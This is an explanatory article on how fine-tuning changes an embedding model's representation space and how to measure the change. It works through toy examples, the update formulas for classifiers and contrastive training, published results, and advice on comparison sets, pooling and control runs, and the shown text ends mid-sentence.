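# Comparing a general embedding model with its fine-tuned version: how the representation space changes and how to measure it

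## What embeddings are and what fine-tuning does to a model

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model assigns to a word, a sentence or a document. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a program can compare two texts by doing arithmetic on their vectors. Search engines and document classifiers depend on this. Companies and research groups publish general-purpose embedding models, and many users then train them further on their own data, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. This further training is called fine-tuning. It changes the vectors the model produces, and researchers can study the changes by encoding the same texts with both the general and the fine-tuned model.

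### Angles and neighbours

General models get their vectors largely from the contexts in which words appear. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces this idea to linguists of the 1950s, who observed that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. But opposites can share contexts too. Writers use both "great" and "terrible" before "film" and after "the acting was", so a general model may well put the two words close together.

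Suppose a toy model gives each word only two numbers, with "great" at (4, 3) and "terrible" at (3, 4). The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, which here is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24. Both vectors have length √(16 + 9) = 5, so the cosine is 24/(5×5) = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so "great" at (8, 6) would also give 0.96.

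Now suppose someone fine-tunes the toy model to tell good reviews from bad ones, and "terrible" moves to (−3, 4) while "great" stays where it was. Their dot product is now −12 + 12 = 0, so two words that were nearly interchangeable in the model have become unrelated.

In one example, Jurafsky and Martin describe each word by how often it occurs near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia. "Information" then has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

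An item's nearest neighbours are the items whose vectors have the highest cosine with its own, and looking at them is often the quickest way to see what a vector represents. In one set of vectors made with GloVe, a widely used method for learning word vectors from co-occurrence counts, the seven nearest neighbours of "frog" are "frogs", "toad", "litoria", "leptodactylidae", "rana", "lizard" and "eleutherodactylus". Most of the unfamiliar words are scientific names of frogs.

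A word's nearest neighbours also depend on how the model was trained. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment by Levy and Goldberg on "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books. When training used a context of two words on either side, the closest words were other fictional schools, such as "Sunnydale". With five words on either side, they were "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". Both lists are valid because training determines which words count as similar. Fine-tuning changes the training, so it can also change a word's neighbours.

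### One vector per word, or one per occurrence

GloVe and the slightly older word2vec each produce a table with one vector per word, so "mouse" has the same vector whether the text is about rodents or computers.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, computes a vector for each occurrence of a word instead. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each in a table. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token by mixing in information from the other tokens. BERT, an early model of this kind, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. After the last layer, "mouse" beside "cheese" and "mouse" beside "keyboard" have different vectors. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, reproduce a map of BERT's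 vectors for "die" in English and German sentences, where the verb, the singular of "dice" and the German article fall into separate clusters.

That leaves a sentence with as many vectors as it has tokens, while search or classification usually calls for one. Reducing them to one is pooling. The most common way is to take the average:

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L

where h₁ to h_L are the vectors of the L tokens after the last layer. Google's EmbeddingGemma 2 works like this. Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, describe a stack of 24 layers with 512 numbers per token. The model averages the token vectors, converts the average to 768 numbers and scales the result to length 1, so that the dot product of two embeddings is already their cosine. Other models single out one token. Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding models, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*,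 introduced, add an end marker to the text and use that marker's vector from the last layer. Classifiers built on BERT usually do the same with a marker at the start.

### What makes a model general

GloVe and BERT both learned from unlabeled text, GloVe by predicting which words occur together and BERT by predicting missing words. The guide *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) treats them as baselines for measuring how much task-specific training adds. Neither was designed to compare sentences. Most current embedding models start from a language model like this and are then trained on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and the passage that answers it.

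An embedding model becomes general by training on pairs from many tasks and fields. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write about 150 million pairs for retrieval, classification, similarity judgements and matching translations, then picked about 12 million good ones for a second stage. Google first trained EmbeddingGemma 2 to imitate the vectors of a larger model, Gemini Embedding 2, and then trained it on paired data from many fields, including code search and medical imaging. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents that larger model, whose embeddings have 3,072 numbers, as one to use unchanged for retrieval, clustering, classification and ranking. Researchers usually test such claims on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which covers ten types of task and more than 250 languages.

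Both Google teams use "fine-tuning" for the last stage of their own model training. For someone who downloads the released model, however, that model is the general one, and fine-tuning means training it further.

### Three ways to fine-tune

The oldest way to fine-tune embeddings applies to tables of word vectors. A classifier takes word vectors as input and predicts a label. Training normally adjusts only the classifier's own weights, but it can also adjust the word vectors. *Word Vectors II*, a set of Stanford lecture notes (Mundra, Peng and colleagues, 2019), illustrates the risk with three words, "Telly", "TV" and "Television", whose vectors start close together on the correct side of the classifier's boundary. Only the first two words appear in the training data. Training moves their vectors, and the boundary moves with them, but the vector for "Television" stays where it was and ends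 up on the wrong side. Mundra, Peng and colleagues advise retraining word vectors only when the training set is large enough to cover most of the vocabulary.

With a transformer, the common method is to put a classification layer on top of the encoder, the part that turns text into vectors. If f(x) is the embedding of text x, the layer computes

p = softmax(W f(x) + b)

W holds one row of weights per class. A class's score is the dot product of its row with the embedding, plus a constant from b. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training lowers −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, by changing W and b, the encoder, or both. Freezing the encoder produces a classifier but leaves the embeddings unchanged, so there is nothing to compare. Even an unfrozen encoder may change only slightly. Jurafsky and Martin note that reasonable accuracy often requires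 only minimal updates, in many cases just to the last few layers.

After training, the classification layer can be removed. In *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, Zhu, Duan and Li (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen3 Embedding to recognise which of 28 Reddit communities a post came from, 17 of them about mental health and 11 about other topics. The smaller model reached an accuracy of about 0.83 and the larger about 0.87. They then kept only the encoder to study how the embeddings of the posts now lay relative to one another.

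Fine-tuning an embedding model can affect more texts than updating a word table, because every text passes through the same layers. A training update on one post can shift the vector of any other text, including texts whose words never occurred in the training data.

The third way, contrastive training, does without a classification layer. It pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes those of non-matching texts apart, and *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* calls it the dominant recipe for modern sentence and retrieval models. For a query q with a matching text p⁺ and some non-matching texts p⁻, the basic loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

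loss = −log [ exp(cos(q, p⁺)/τ) / ( exp(cos(q, p⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(cos(q, p⁻)/τ) ) ]

The sum runs over the non-matching texts, and τ, the temperature, is a small number that sets how strongly a difference in cosine affects the loss. If τ is 0.1 and there is one non-matching text, a cosine with the query of 0.8 for the match and 0.7 for the non-match gives a fraction of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. If training moves the cosines to 0.9 and 0.4, the fraction rises to 0.993 and the loss falls below 0.01.

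Non-matching texts are easy to find. Training handles the pairs in batches, so the matches of the other queries in the batch can serve as a query's non-matches. This goes wrong when the data are labelled classes, because if the query is a positive review, another positive review in the batch is also a match. Shanbhogue and colleagues therefore leave a pair out of the sum when it has the same target as the query, and they point out that this matters most for classification, where there are few distinct labels.

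The same labelled reviews could be used with either of the last two methods, but the resulting spaces may differ. Training with a classification layer requires the classes to fall on different sides of a boundary, and the arrangement of texts on each side matters much less. Contrastive training directly adjusts the cosines that a search system will later use to rank its results.

### Why compare the two versions

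The simplest reason to compare the two models is to check that fine-tuning had its intended effect. If "great" and "terrible" still have a cosine similarity of 0.96 after training on sentiment, either something went wrong or the classification layer learned the task while the embeddings hardly changed.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at other tasks. Training on sentiment labels doesn't reward a model for telling a review of a horror film from a review of a restaurant, so it may lose some of that ability, and tests of sentiment alone won't reveal the loss. General models can have the same problem. Schechter Vera and colleagues found that performance on some tasks got worse during their last training stage because the model overfitted, meaning that it fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones. They limited the damage by averaging the final weights with those from a much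 earlier point in the same run.

A model can also pick up associations by accident, even when its accuracy is high. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model could sort Reddit posts correctly by each community's jargon and style while capturing little about the symptoms people describe. Checking its predictions against the labels would not reveal this, because both style and symptoms can lead to the right answer. Examining its embeddings might, if posts about similar symptoms from different communities lie far apart. In *Embedding Comparator*, Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan (2022) interviewed 13 people who work with embeddings and report that they compare general models with fine-tuned ones, among other comparisons.

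A single coordinate of an embedding has no fixed meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other doesn't directly show what changed. A property such as sentiment or text length is usually spread over many coordinates. A word can also be close to others for several reasons at once. Mundra and colleagues give the example of "nokia", which may lie near "samsung" because both are electronics companies and near "finland" because Nokia is Finnish.

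All the coordinates can also change while the cosines between words stay the same. In the general toy model, "great" is at (4, 3) and "terrible" is at (3, 4). Rotating the whole plane by 90 degrees moves "great" to (−3, 4), where fine-tuning had put "terrible", and moves "terrible" to (−4, 3). The cosine between "great" and "terrible" is still 24/25, and every word keeps the same neighbours. A loss that depends only on cosines has the same value before and after the rotation, so it does not keep the coordinates in place. They may still stay roughly in place because the fine-tuned model starts from the general model's weights, but this needs to be checked.

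So "what changed" has to mean a change in relations among items, such as which texts are close to each other and which groups have moved together or apart. Measuring closeness also requires care, because a cosine of 0.9 can indicate closely related items in one model and be ordinary in another, even when the second is a fine-tuned copy of the first. Jurafsky and Martin warn that in the last layer of BERT and similar models, the vectors of two randomly chosen words can have a cosine close to 1, because nearly all the vectors point in much the same direction.

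## How training for a task moves the vectors

Fine-tuning changes a model in many small steps. At each step, the training program uses some labelled texts to compute the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and shifts every trainable number slightly the opposite way. For a simple classifier built on a table of word vectors, we can calculate by hand how a step changes each word's vector. The calculation shows why training on sentiment separates "great" from "terrible", and why it can also move words that have little to do with sentiment.

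### The update for a single text

Suppose a classifier looks up the vectors v₁ to vₙ of the n words in a review, averages them, and turns the average into a probability p that the review is positive:

h = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This classifier is the softmax layer for two classes. The label y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The loss is again −log of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class.

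To find the gradient for one word's vector, write z for w · h + b and multiply three derivatives. The loss changes with z at the rate p − y, z changes with h at the rate w, and h changes with each word vector at the rate 1/n. So

gradient for vᵢ = (p − y) w / n

and a training step with learning rate η, a small number that sets the step size, replaces vᵢ with

vᵢ + η (y − p) w / n

The added term is the same for every word in the review, so "the" moves as far as "superb". In a ten-word positive review, each word moves by 0.07ηw if the classifier gives the review p = 0.3, but by only 0.005ηw if it gives p = 0.95. The words of a negative review move in the opposite direction. A word that occurs twice in a review moves twice as far.

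All these moves run along w, which training also adjusts. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows that if w starts at zero, the first training step points it from the average vector of the negative texts towards the average vector of the positive ones. Training therefore starts with the direction in which the general model already separates the classes, then moves words further apart along it. Because w keeps turning a little during training, real words follow slightly curved paths.

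With more than two classes, w becomes a set of weight vectors, one per class. The gradient for the text's embedding is then the sum of (pⱼ − yⱼ)wⱼ over all classes j, where yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The same formula appears in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025). The factors pⱼ − yⱼ add up to zero, so with m classes the moves at any one step span at most m − 1 directions. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) similarly shows that any m-class classifier that adds up word vectors has an equivalent whose word vectors have only m − 1 dimensions. Two-way sentiment therefore needs one direction, and the 28 Reddit communities that Zhu and colleagues used need at most 27.

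### Which words move furthest

Adding up the updates over one pass through the training data gives a word's total move:

total move = η w × sum of (c/n)(y − p)

The sum runs over the texts that contain the word, and c is the number of times the word occurs in each text. So a word's vector moves far if the word is frequent and the errors y − p on those texts mostly have the same sign.

Early in training, p is close to 0.5 for every text. A word that occurs in positive reviews 80% of the time then has an average error of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, so its vector moves in the direction of w. If half of the reviews containing "film" are positive, the updates to its vector cancel and it stays roughly where it was, even if the word is far more frequent. Later, the classifier gets the easy reviews right and their errors shrink, so most of the remaining movement comes from words in reviews that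 it still gets wrong.

A word's meaning doesn't affect how it moves. If "generous" occurs mostly in negative reviews, it moves down with the insults. Neutral words can move too when the classes are unbalanced. If 80% of training reviews are positive and p starts at 0.5, even "the" has an average error of 0.3 and keeps moving up until the constant b has adjusted to the imbalance.

Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, derive the same rule for a network that sums its word vectors, with an extra factor for the network's nonlinearity. They also tested how closely vectors follow the labels. In one experiment, they put the same token into every sequence and drew the labels at random from a chosen distribution. After brief training, applying the network's output weights to that token's vector alone gave nearly the same distribution. In another, the label was the sum of two numbers, wrapping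 around like the hours on a clock, so every number had the same distribution of labels. Early in training, the numbers' vectors all pointed in almost the same direction. They separated only later, when they began to reflect how each number's label depends on the number it is paired with.

Yao and colleagues started from vectors close to zero, which makes the labels dominate at first. Their formula for the update also applies to fine-tuning, but the order of events may differ because fine-tuning starts from full-sized vectors.

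### "Good" and "bad" in film reviews

Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, published a well-known early example of such a change. Kim took word2vec vectors, which came from 100 billion words of Google News, and trained a network on top of them to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. One version of the network held two copies of every word vector. Training changed one copy and left the other fixed, so the two can be compared directly. These are the four nearest neighbours, by cosine similarity, of five tokens:

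| Token | Neighbours in the fixed copy | Neighbours in the tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| bad | good, terrible, horrible, lousy | terrible, horrible, lousy, stupid |
| good | great, bad, terrific, decent | nice, decent, solid, terrific |
| n't | os, ca, ireland, wo | not, never, nothing, neither |
| ! | 2,500, entire, jez, changer | 2,500, lush, beautiful, terrific |
| , | decasia, abysmally, demise, valiant | but, dragon, a, and |

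In word2vec, the word closest to "bad" is "good". After tuning, neither word is among the other's four nearest neighbours. Kim's text describes "good" as most similar to "bad", but in the table the word closest to "good" is "great", with "bad" second. Neighbour lists are often asymmetric like this, because a word can be another word's nearest neighbour and still have a closer neighbour itself.

The punctuation marks show the effect of the labels more clearly, because word2vec had no vectors for them. Kim initialized them at random, so their neighbours in the fixed copy are meaningless. In the right-hand column, every neighbour of "!" except the leftover "2,500" comes from training on the review sentences, where exclamation marks go with enthusiasm.

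Kim's network is more complicated than the averaging classifier. It slides 300 filters over windows of three to five words and keeps only each filter's highest value in the sentence. A word gets an update from a filter only if it lies in that filter's highest-scoring window, and the direction of the update depends on the filter and the word's position in the window. The neighbours still changed roughly as one would expect from the simple formula.

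The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Mandelbaum and Shalev (2016), in *Word Embeddings and Their Use In Sentence Classification Tasks*, later rebuilt the network and repeated most of the comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with fixed and with tuned vectors:

| Task | Kim, fixed | Kim, tuned | Mandelbaum and Shalev, fixed | Mandelbaum and Shalev, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
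| Film reviews, two classes (MR) | 81.0 | 81.5 | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| Film reviews, two classes (SST-2) | 86.8 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| Film reviews, five grades (SST-1) | 45.5 | 48.0 | 48.1 | 47.3 |
| Subjective or objective | 93.0 | 93.4 | 92.5 | 93.0 |
| Type of question | 92.8 | 93.6 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Product reviews | 84.7 | 84.3 | – | – |
| Opinion polarity | 89.6 | 89.5 | – | – |

The neighbour lists come from training on SST-2, where accuracy rose by 0.4 points, or about seven of the 1,821 test sentences. The two-copy network did somewhat better, at 88.1. Kim's largest gain, on five-grade reviews, became a loss in the repetition. So a space can change a great deal while accuracy hardly changes, probably because the layers above can learn to tell "good" from "bad" even when the two words' vectors are close.

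Tuning made a large difference when many words had no general vector. Mandelbaum and Shalev also trained the network to recognise which of ten people had written a tweet. Word2vec lacked almost half of the vocabulary, including hashtags and emoticons, so those words started with random vectors. Accuracy was 83.8% when these vectors stayed fixed and 89.2% when training could change them.

### Words that the training data lack

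A word that never occurs in the training data has no terms to sum in the formula for the total move, so its vector stays where it was. In the Stanford example, "Telly" and "TV" moved but "Television" did not, which left it on the wrong side of the boundary.

Vectors for words that don't occur in the training data still move if the loss includes a penalty on the size of the vectors. Mundra and colleagues recommend adding λ times the sum of the squares of all the weights and word vectors, because the word vectors contain so many parameters that could overfit. A vocabulary of 400,000 words with 100 numbers each has 40 million parameters, compared with 200 weights in a two-class softmax layer. The gradient of the penalty for a vector v is 2λv, so at each step the penalty shortens every vector by the same small proportion. Vectors for unseen words therefore shrink towards zero but keep their directions,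 so their cosines with one another don't change.

Madhyastha, Bansal and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping Unseen Words to Task-Trained Embedding Spaces*, studied the problem with a parser, a program that works out which word in a sentence depends on which. Training on newspaper text changed only the vectors of words in that text. "Horrible", "poor", "marvelous" and "magnificent" did not appear in it, and in a two-dimensional map of the trained space these four lay apart from all the trained words. When the researchers ran the parser on emails, reviews and other web text, 7 to 11% of the vocabulary had not appeared in its training text.

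To fix this, they trained a small second network on the words that had moved, to predict a word's new vector from its old one, and then applied it to the unseen words. The share of words that the parser attached correctly in web text rose from 84.2% to 84.8%, and from 82.1% to 83.2% in sentences with at least one unseen word. The network sometimes misplaced words, for example by putting "google" next to "damned", "look" and "hash".

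They also tried replacing the vectors of all words with predicted ones, including words that were frequent in training. Accuracy on their development data was then 84.1%, the same as without any mapping, compared with 85.0% when they replaced only the vectors of unseen and rare words. So a frequent word's old position isn't enough to predict its new one. The formula suggests why, since two words whose vectors start close together can occur in texts with quite different labels.

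### Nine words in two dimensions

A small invented example illustrates these effects. It has nine words, each with a vector of two numbers. The first number is high for words that express a judgement and close to zero for words about the subject of a film. Training uses w = (0, 1), so it can change only the second number.

| Word | Before | Move | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (3.0, 0.2) | +1.5 | (3.0, 1.7) |
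| nice | (2.8, 0.5) | +1.5 | (2.8, 2.0) |
| bad | (3.0, −0.1) | −1.5 | (3.0, −1.6) |
| awful | (3.3, −0.5) | −1.5 | (3.3, −2.0) |
| generous | (2.5, 0.9) | −1.5 | (2.5, −0.6) |
| superb | (3.4, 0.4) | 0 | (3.4, 0.4) |
| film | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| director | (0.2, 0.3) | 0 | (0.2, 0.3) |
| actor | (−0.3, 0.1) | 0 | (−0.3, 0.1) |

"Good" and "nice" occur in positive reviews, and "bad" and "awful" occur in negative ones. "Generous" moves down with "bad" and "awful" because, in this invented data set, it is frequent in sarcastic negative reviews ("a generous two hours of nothing"). "Superb" never occurs in the training data. The three topic words occur equally often in both kinds of review, so their updates cancel.

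The equal moves of 1.5 are a simplification. They assume a learning rate of 1, ten-word reviews, errors that stay at 0.5, and 30 occurrences of each word, with each occurrence moving the word by 0.05. In real training, the words would have different frequencies and the errors would shrink.

Before training, the closest word to "good" is "bad", at a straight-line distance of 0.30, followed by "nice" at 0.36. After training, "bad" is 3.30 away, while "nice" is still 0.36 away because it moved by the same amount and in the same direction as "good". The cosine similarity of "good" and "bad" falls from 0.995 to 0.54. Cosine similarity is undefined for "film" because its vector is all zeros. The distance between "good" and "superb" grows from 0.45 to 1.36, even though only "good" moved.

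### Shared weights

In a transformer, where all texts share the same weights, the same chain of derivatives shows how a training step on one text moves another. Let J(x) be the table of derivatives of the embedding f(x) with respect to every weight in the encoder. A training step on text x changes the weights by η(y − p)J(x)ᵀw, where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. The embedding of some other text x′ then moves by approximately

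η (y − p) J(x′) J(x)ᵀ w

The product J(x′)J(x)ᵀ measures how much the two embeddings depend on the same weights. For the averaging classifier, if the texts have n and n′ words, share k of them, and neither text repeats a word, the product is k/(nn′), so a text that shares no words with x doesn't move. In a transformer the product is rarely zero, and it is a full matrix rather than a single number, so it can change the direction of w, and different texts can move in different directions.

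*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) offers evidence that fine-tuning moves the vectors of texts unrelated to the training data. The researchers took 33 language models fine-tuned on something narrow, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' internal vectors at the first five tokens. When they translated this average difference back into words, they found words related to the training topic, even though the web texts had nothing to do with the training data. An AI agent that could see these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated texts into the training data mostly removed the shift.

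These models generate text, and the vectors came from a middle layer, so the size of the effect may differ in an embedding model. An earlier study, *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020), found much less movement outside the training topic. It trained BERT on three tasks: parsing, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and finding answers in a passage. For the last two, it compared the similarities among 5,000 tokens before and after fine-tuning, using both texts from the task and random Wikipedia sentences. The similarities changed much more for texts from the task, and mostly in the top layers.

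The two findings are compatible. If unrelated texts all move slightly in the same direction, the shift is clear in an average over 10,000 of them, but it barely changes the relative similarities between tokens.

Unequal movement can cause a milder form of the "Television" problem. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) attributes poor accuracy on unfamiliar data to this unequal movement. Fine-tuning changes the embeddings of texts or images like those in the training data more than it changes others, and the classification layer adapts to the embeddings that changed more. The paper's remedy is to train the classification layer first, with the encoder frozen, and then train both. In the formula, w then already fits the task when the encoder starts to change, so the errors y − p are smaller and the embeddings move less. In the paper's experiments,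 this improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

### Pulling together and spreading out

A contrastive loss has no w. What takes its place is the embeddings of the other texts in the batch. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, so that cosines are dot products. Let P⁺ be the fraction inside the logarithm of the contrastive loss, that is, the matching text's share of the total, and let Pⱼ be the corresponding share of non-matching text j. One training step then moves the query's embedding q in the direction

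(1/τ) [ (1 − P⁺) p⁺ − (P₁p₁⁻ + P₂p₂⁻ + …) ]

The first part pulls q towards its match p⁺, and the rest pushes it away from the non-matching texts. The shares add up to 1, so the weights of the pushes add up to the weight of the pull. In the earlier example with a temperature of 0.1, training raised P⁺ from 0.73 to 0.993. This reduced the weight of the pull from 2.7 to 0.07, so this pair has almost no further effect.

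Contrastive training pushes some non-matching texts away from the query much harder than others. At the same temperature of 0.1, a non-matching text with a cosine of 0.7 gets about 148 times the weight of one with a cosine of 0.2 (e^(0.5/0.1)). Most of the push therefore acts on texts that are close to the query but shouldn't be. The direction of the push also differs from one query to the next, whereas a two-class classification layer pushes all embeddings along the single direction w, though the model's shared weights then change the direction in which the embeddings move.

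Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out where this leads if training could go on until the loss is as low as possible. As the number M of non-matching texts grows, the loss minus log M approaches the sum of two terms:

−(1/τ) × average of cos(x, x⁺)

average over x of log [ average over x⁻ of exp(cos(x, x⁻)/τ) ]

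The first is lowest when both members of every matching pair have the same embedding, a property called alignment. The second is lowest when the embeddings spread evenly over the whole sphere of vectors of length 1, a property called uniformity. A real encoder has to compromise between the two. For instance, no encoder can reach both ideals when the pairs come from a finite set of items.

Their analysis assumes that the non-matching texts are a random sample of all the data. Training with class labels breaks this assumption. If any two positive reviews count as a match and only negative reviews count as non-matches, the loss is lowest when all positive reviews are at one point and all negative reviews are at the opposite point. Differences within each class, such as those between reviews of a horror film and reviews of a comedy, would vanish. Training stops well before reaching this arrangement,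 but it moves the vectors toward it.

How much training spreads the vectors depends on the choice of non-matching texts. Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, fine-tuned a general sentence model on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms and of terms with their definitions. They estimated the spread from the average cosine of 10,000 random pairs of texts, which fell from 0.303 before training to 0.166 after training with the contrastive loss alone, and to 0.015 when they added a second loss with deliberately wrong definitions, such as one with a "not" inserted. Adding the wrong definitions therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the total drop.

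Those three figures are for embeddings that average the last four layers. With the model's usual pooling, which uses only the last layer, the average cosine fell from 0.126 to 0.012. Mohr and colleagues also calculated the effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which the embeddings vary. It stayed at 247 with the usual pooling, so they conclude that fine-tuning rearranges the space without expanding it. But it rose from 177 to 239 with the four-layer average, so that conclusion depends on the pooling. They trained each version only once.

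How the vectors move also depends on which pairs the training data contain. Mohr and colleagues tested whether the model could find the right paraphrase of a short phrase among 4,000 candidates. For phrases like "red car", which means a car that is red, the model ranked the right paraphrase first 33% of the time before fine-tuning and 40% after. For phrases like "electric car", where the reader has to supply the link between the two words, the figure fell from 36% to 19%. Across all types of phrase, it barely changed, from 23.5% to 23.4%.

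## Setting up a fair comparison

The choice of pooling changed one of Mohr and colleagues' conclusions, and a second training run might have changed it too. To avoid such doubts, a researcher has to decide before measuring anything which texts to encode, how to turn them into vectors, and which extra models to train as controls.

### The comparison set

The comparison set is the collection of words or texts that both models encode. Texts from the task show whether training had its intended effect, and general texts show side effects. It's better to encode both kinds and report the results separately. Merchant and colleagues found that Wikipedia sentences changed much less than their task texts, so the result for a mixed set would have depended on the proportion of each. It's also necessary to decide whether a task text's neighbours may come from the general texts, because adding texts to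 the pool changes neighbourhoods even when no vector moves. A set of words should include some that are missing from the training data, since training may leave their vectors unchanged while moving others.

Most of the task texts should be ones the model didn't train on. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) found that fine-tuning makes training and test texts diverge, so results from training texts may not hold for new ones.

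If the texts are passages from longer documents, one passage per document is enough. Two passages from the same document share a topic and style, so they are likely to be neighbours in both spaces, which makes the spaces look more alike. *ChEmbed* (Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues, 2025) used one passage per document for chemistry papers and encyclopedia pages.

Passages from the same paper also make the sample look larger than it is. Suppose texts keep 40% of their nearest neighbours on average after fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between texts. With 400 independent texts, the standard error of the average is 0.2/√400 = 0.01. If the 400 texts are instead five passages from each of 80 papers, and passages from the same paper change in the same way, the standard error is 0.2/√80 ≈ 0.022.

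The number of texts also affects how many neighbours two spaces share by chance. In two unrelated spaces with n texts, a text keeps on average a fraction k/(n − 1) of its k nearest neighbours. For k = 10, that is 10% with 101 texts and 1% with 1,001. Some scores for whole spaces are also biased with few texts. In *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, Du and Nguyen (2023) compared fine-tuned models on random halves of their test sets and got nearly the same scores each time, but the scores varied more when they used only a tenth of the texts.

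Adding test texts doesn't reduce the noise from training. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) estimates the noise from both training and the choice of test sentences for an encoder of Latin sentences. Resampling the 1,189 test sentences gave a 95% interval of about ±0.03 for the share of searches in which the right sentence came first. Retraining with three random seeds gave a standard deviation of 0.029. Because a 95% interval extends about two standard deviations each way, retraining added roughly twice as much noise as sampling did, although the paper calls the two comparable. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise from retraining.

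### From text to vector

The comparison should normally use the vectors that a search system or classifier would use, which usually come from the last layer. Fine-tuning often changes mainly the top layers, so someone who looked only at a middle layer might conclude that little had changed.

Both models also need the same pooling. Zhou and Srikumar used the start marker's vector to represent a sentence, and averaged the vectors of a word's pieces when the tokenizer had split it. The choice is harder if the general model was built for averaging and the classifier was trained on the start marker. Each pooling method suits one of the models better, so it's safest to report results with both methods.

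Fine-tuned models sometimes use a new vocabulary. Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues added 900 chemical tokens to a general search model, so that "acetaminophen" was split into "acet", "amino" and "phen" instead of "ace", "tam", "ino", "ph" and "en". They also trained a version with the original tokenizer and used it as their main model for comparing the spaces, because its differences from the general model can't come from the tokenizer.

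Many search models are designed to take a short prefix before each text. The chemistry study used "search_document:" for all the models. To see what can happen if someone forgets the prefix, suppose a toy model averages the vectors of a text's tokens, and the prefix is a single token with the vector (4, 4). Each of four texts is one word.

| Text | Vector with prefix | Cosine with A | Vector without prefix | Cosine with A |
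|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | – | (4, 0) | – |
| B | (2.5, 2) | 0.98 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| C | (6, 3) | 1.00 | (8, 2) | 0.97 |
| D | (2, 4) | 0.80 | (0, 4) | 0 |

Now suppose someone encodes the texts with the prefix and then again without it, with no fine-tuning in between. The weights are the same, but the cosine of A and D falls from 0.80 to 0, as if contrastive training had spread the texts out. A's nearest neighbour also changes from C to B. In a transformer, the prefix also affects the vectors of all the other tokens, so the error is harder to recognise.

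Forgetting to scale the vectors to length 1 can have a similar effect. Many programs find neighbours by dot product, which equals the cosine only for vectors of length 1. Without the prefix, A's dot product is 4 with B and 32 with C, so C is its nearest neighbour. After scaling, the dot products are 1 and 0.97, so B is nearest. If only one model's vectors are scaled, A appears to have a new neighbour. Scaling discards the lengths, which may have changed for a real reason, such as a penalty on large vectors, so the unscaled vectors are worth saving too.

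One test catches all these mistakes. It loads the general model's weights into the program that encodes texts with the fine-tuned model, then compares the results with the general model's vectors. Apart from rounding, every text should have the same vector and the same neighbours. The test also fails if dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, is left on.

### Control runs

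Suppose the texts keep 40% of their neighbours after fine-tuning. The labels, the training texts and chance may all have contributed to the change. Extra training runs can help separate these causes:

| Models to compare | What differs | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|
| General model and fine-tuned model | All the further training | The total change, whatever its cause |
| Two fine-tuned runs with the same seed | Nothing that anyone chose | Noise from hardware and software |
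| Two fine-tuned runs with different seeds | Order of the texts, starting weights of new layers | The noise level of the method |
| General model and run without labels | Training on the task's texts | The effect of the domain |
| Run without labels and fine-tuned model | The labels and the loss | The effect of the task, mixed with that of the loss |
| General model and run with shuffled labels | Training on meaningless labels | What this kind of training does without a real task |
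| Run with shuffled labels and fine-tuned model | Whether the labels fit the texts | The effect of having a real task |

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in training. Two fine-tuned models that differ only in their seeds started from the same general model and learned the same task, so the differences between them are noise. To see how much of a text's movement is noise, suppose that each run moves its vector by a systematic part s, the same in every run, plus a random part that averages zero and is independent between runs. Let G be the text's embedding in the general model, F₁ and F₂ its embeddings in two fine-tuned runs, and r² the average squared length of the random part. If all three embeddings are in coordinates that can be compared, then

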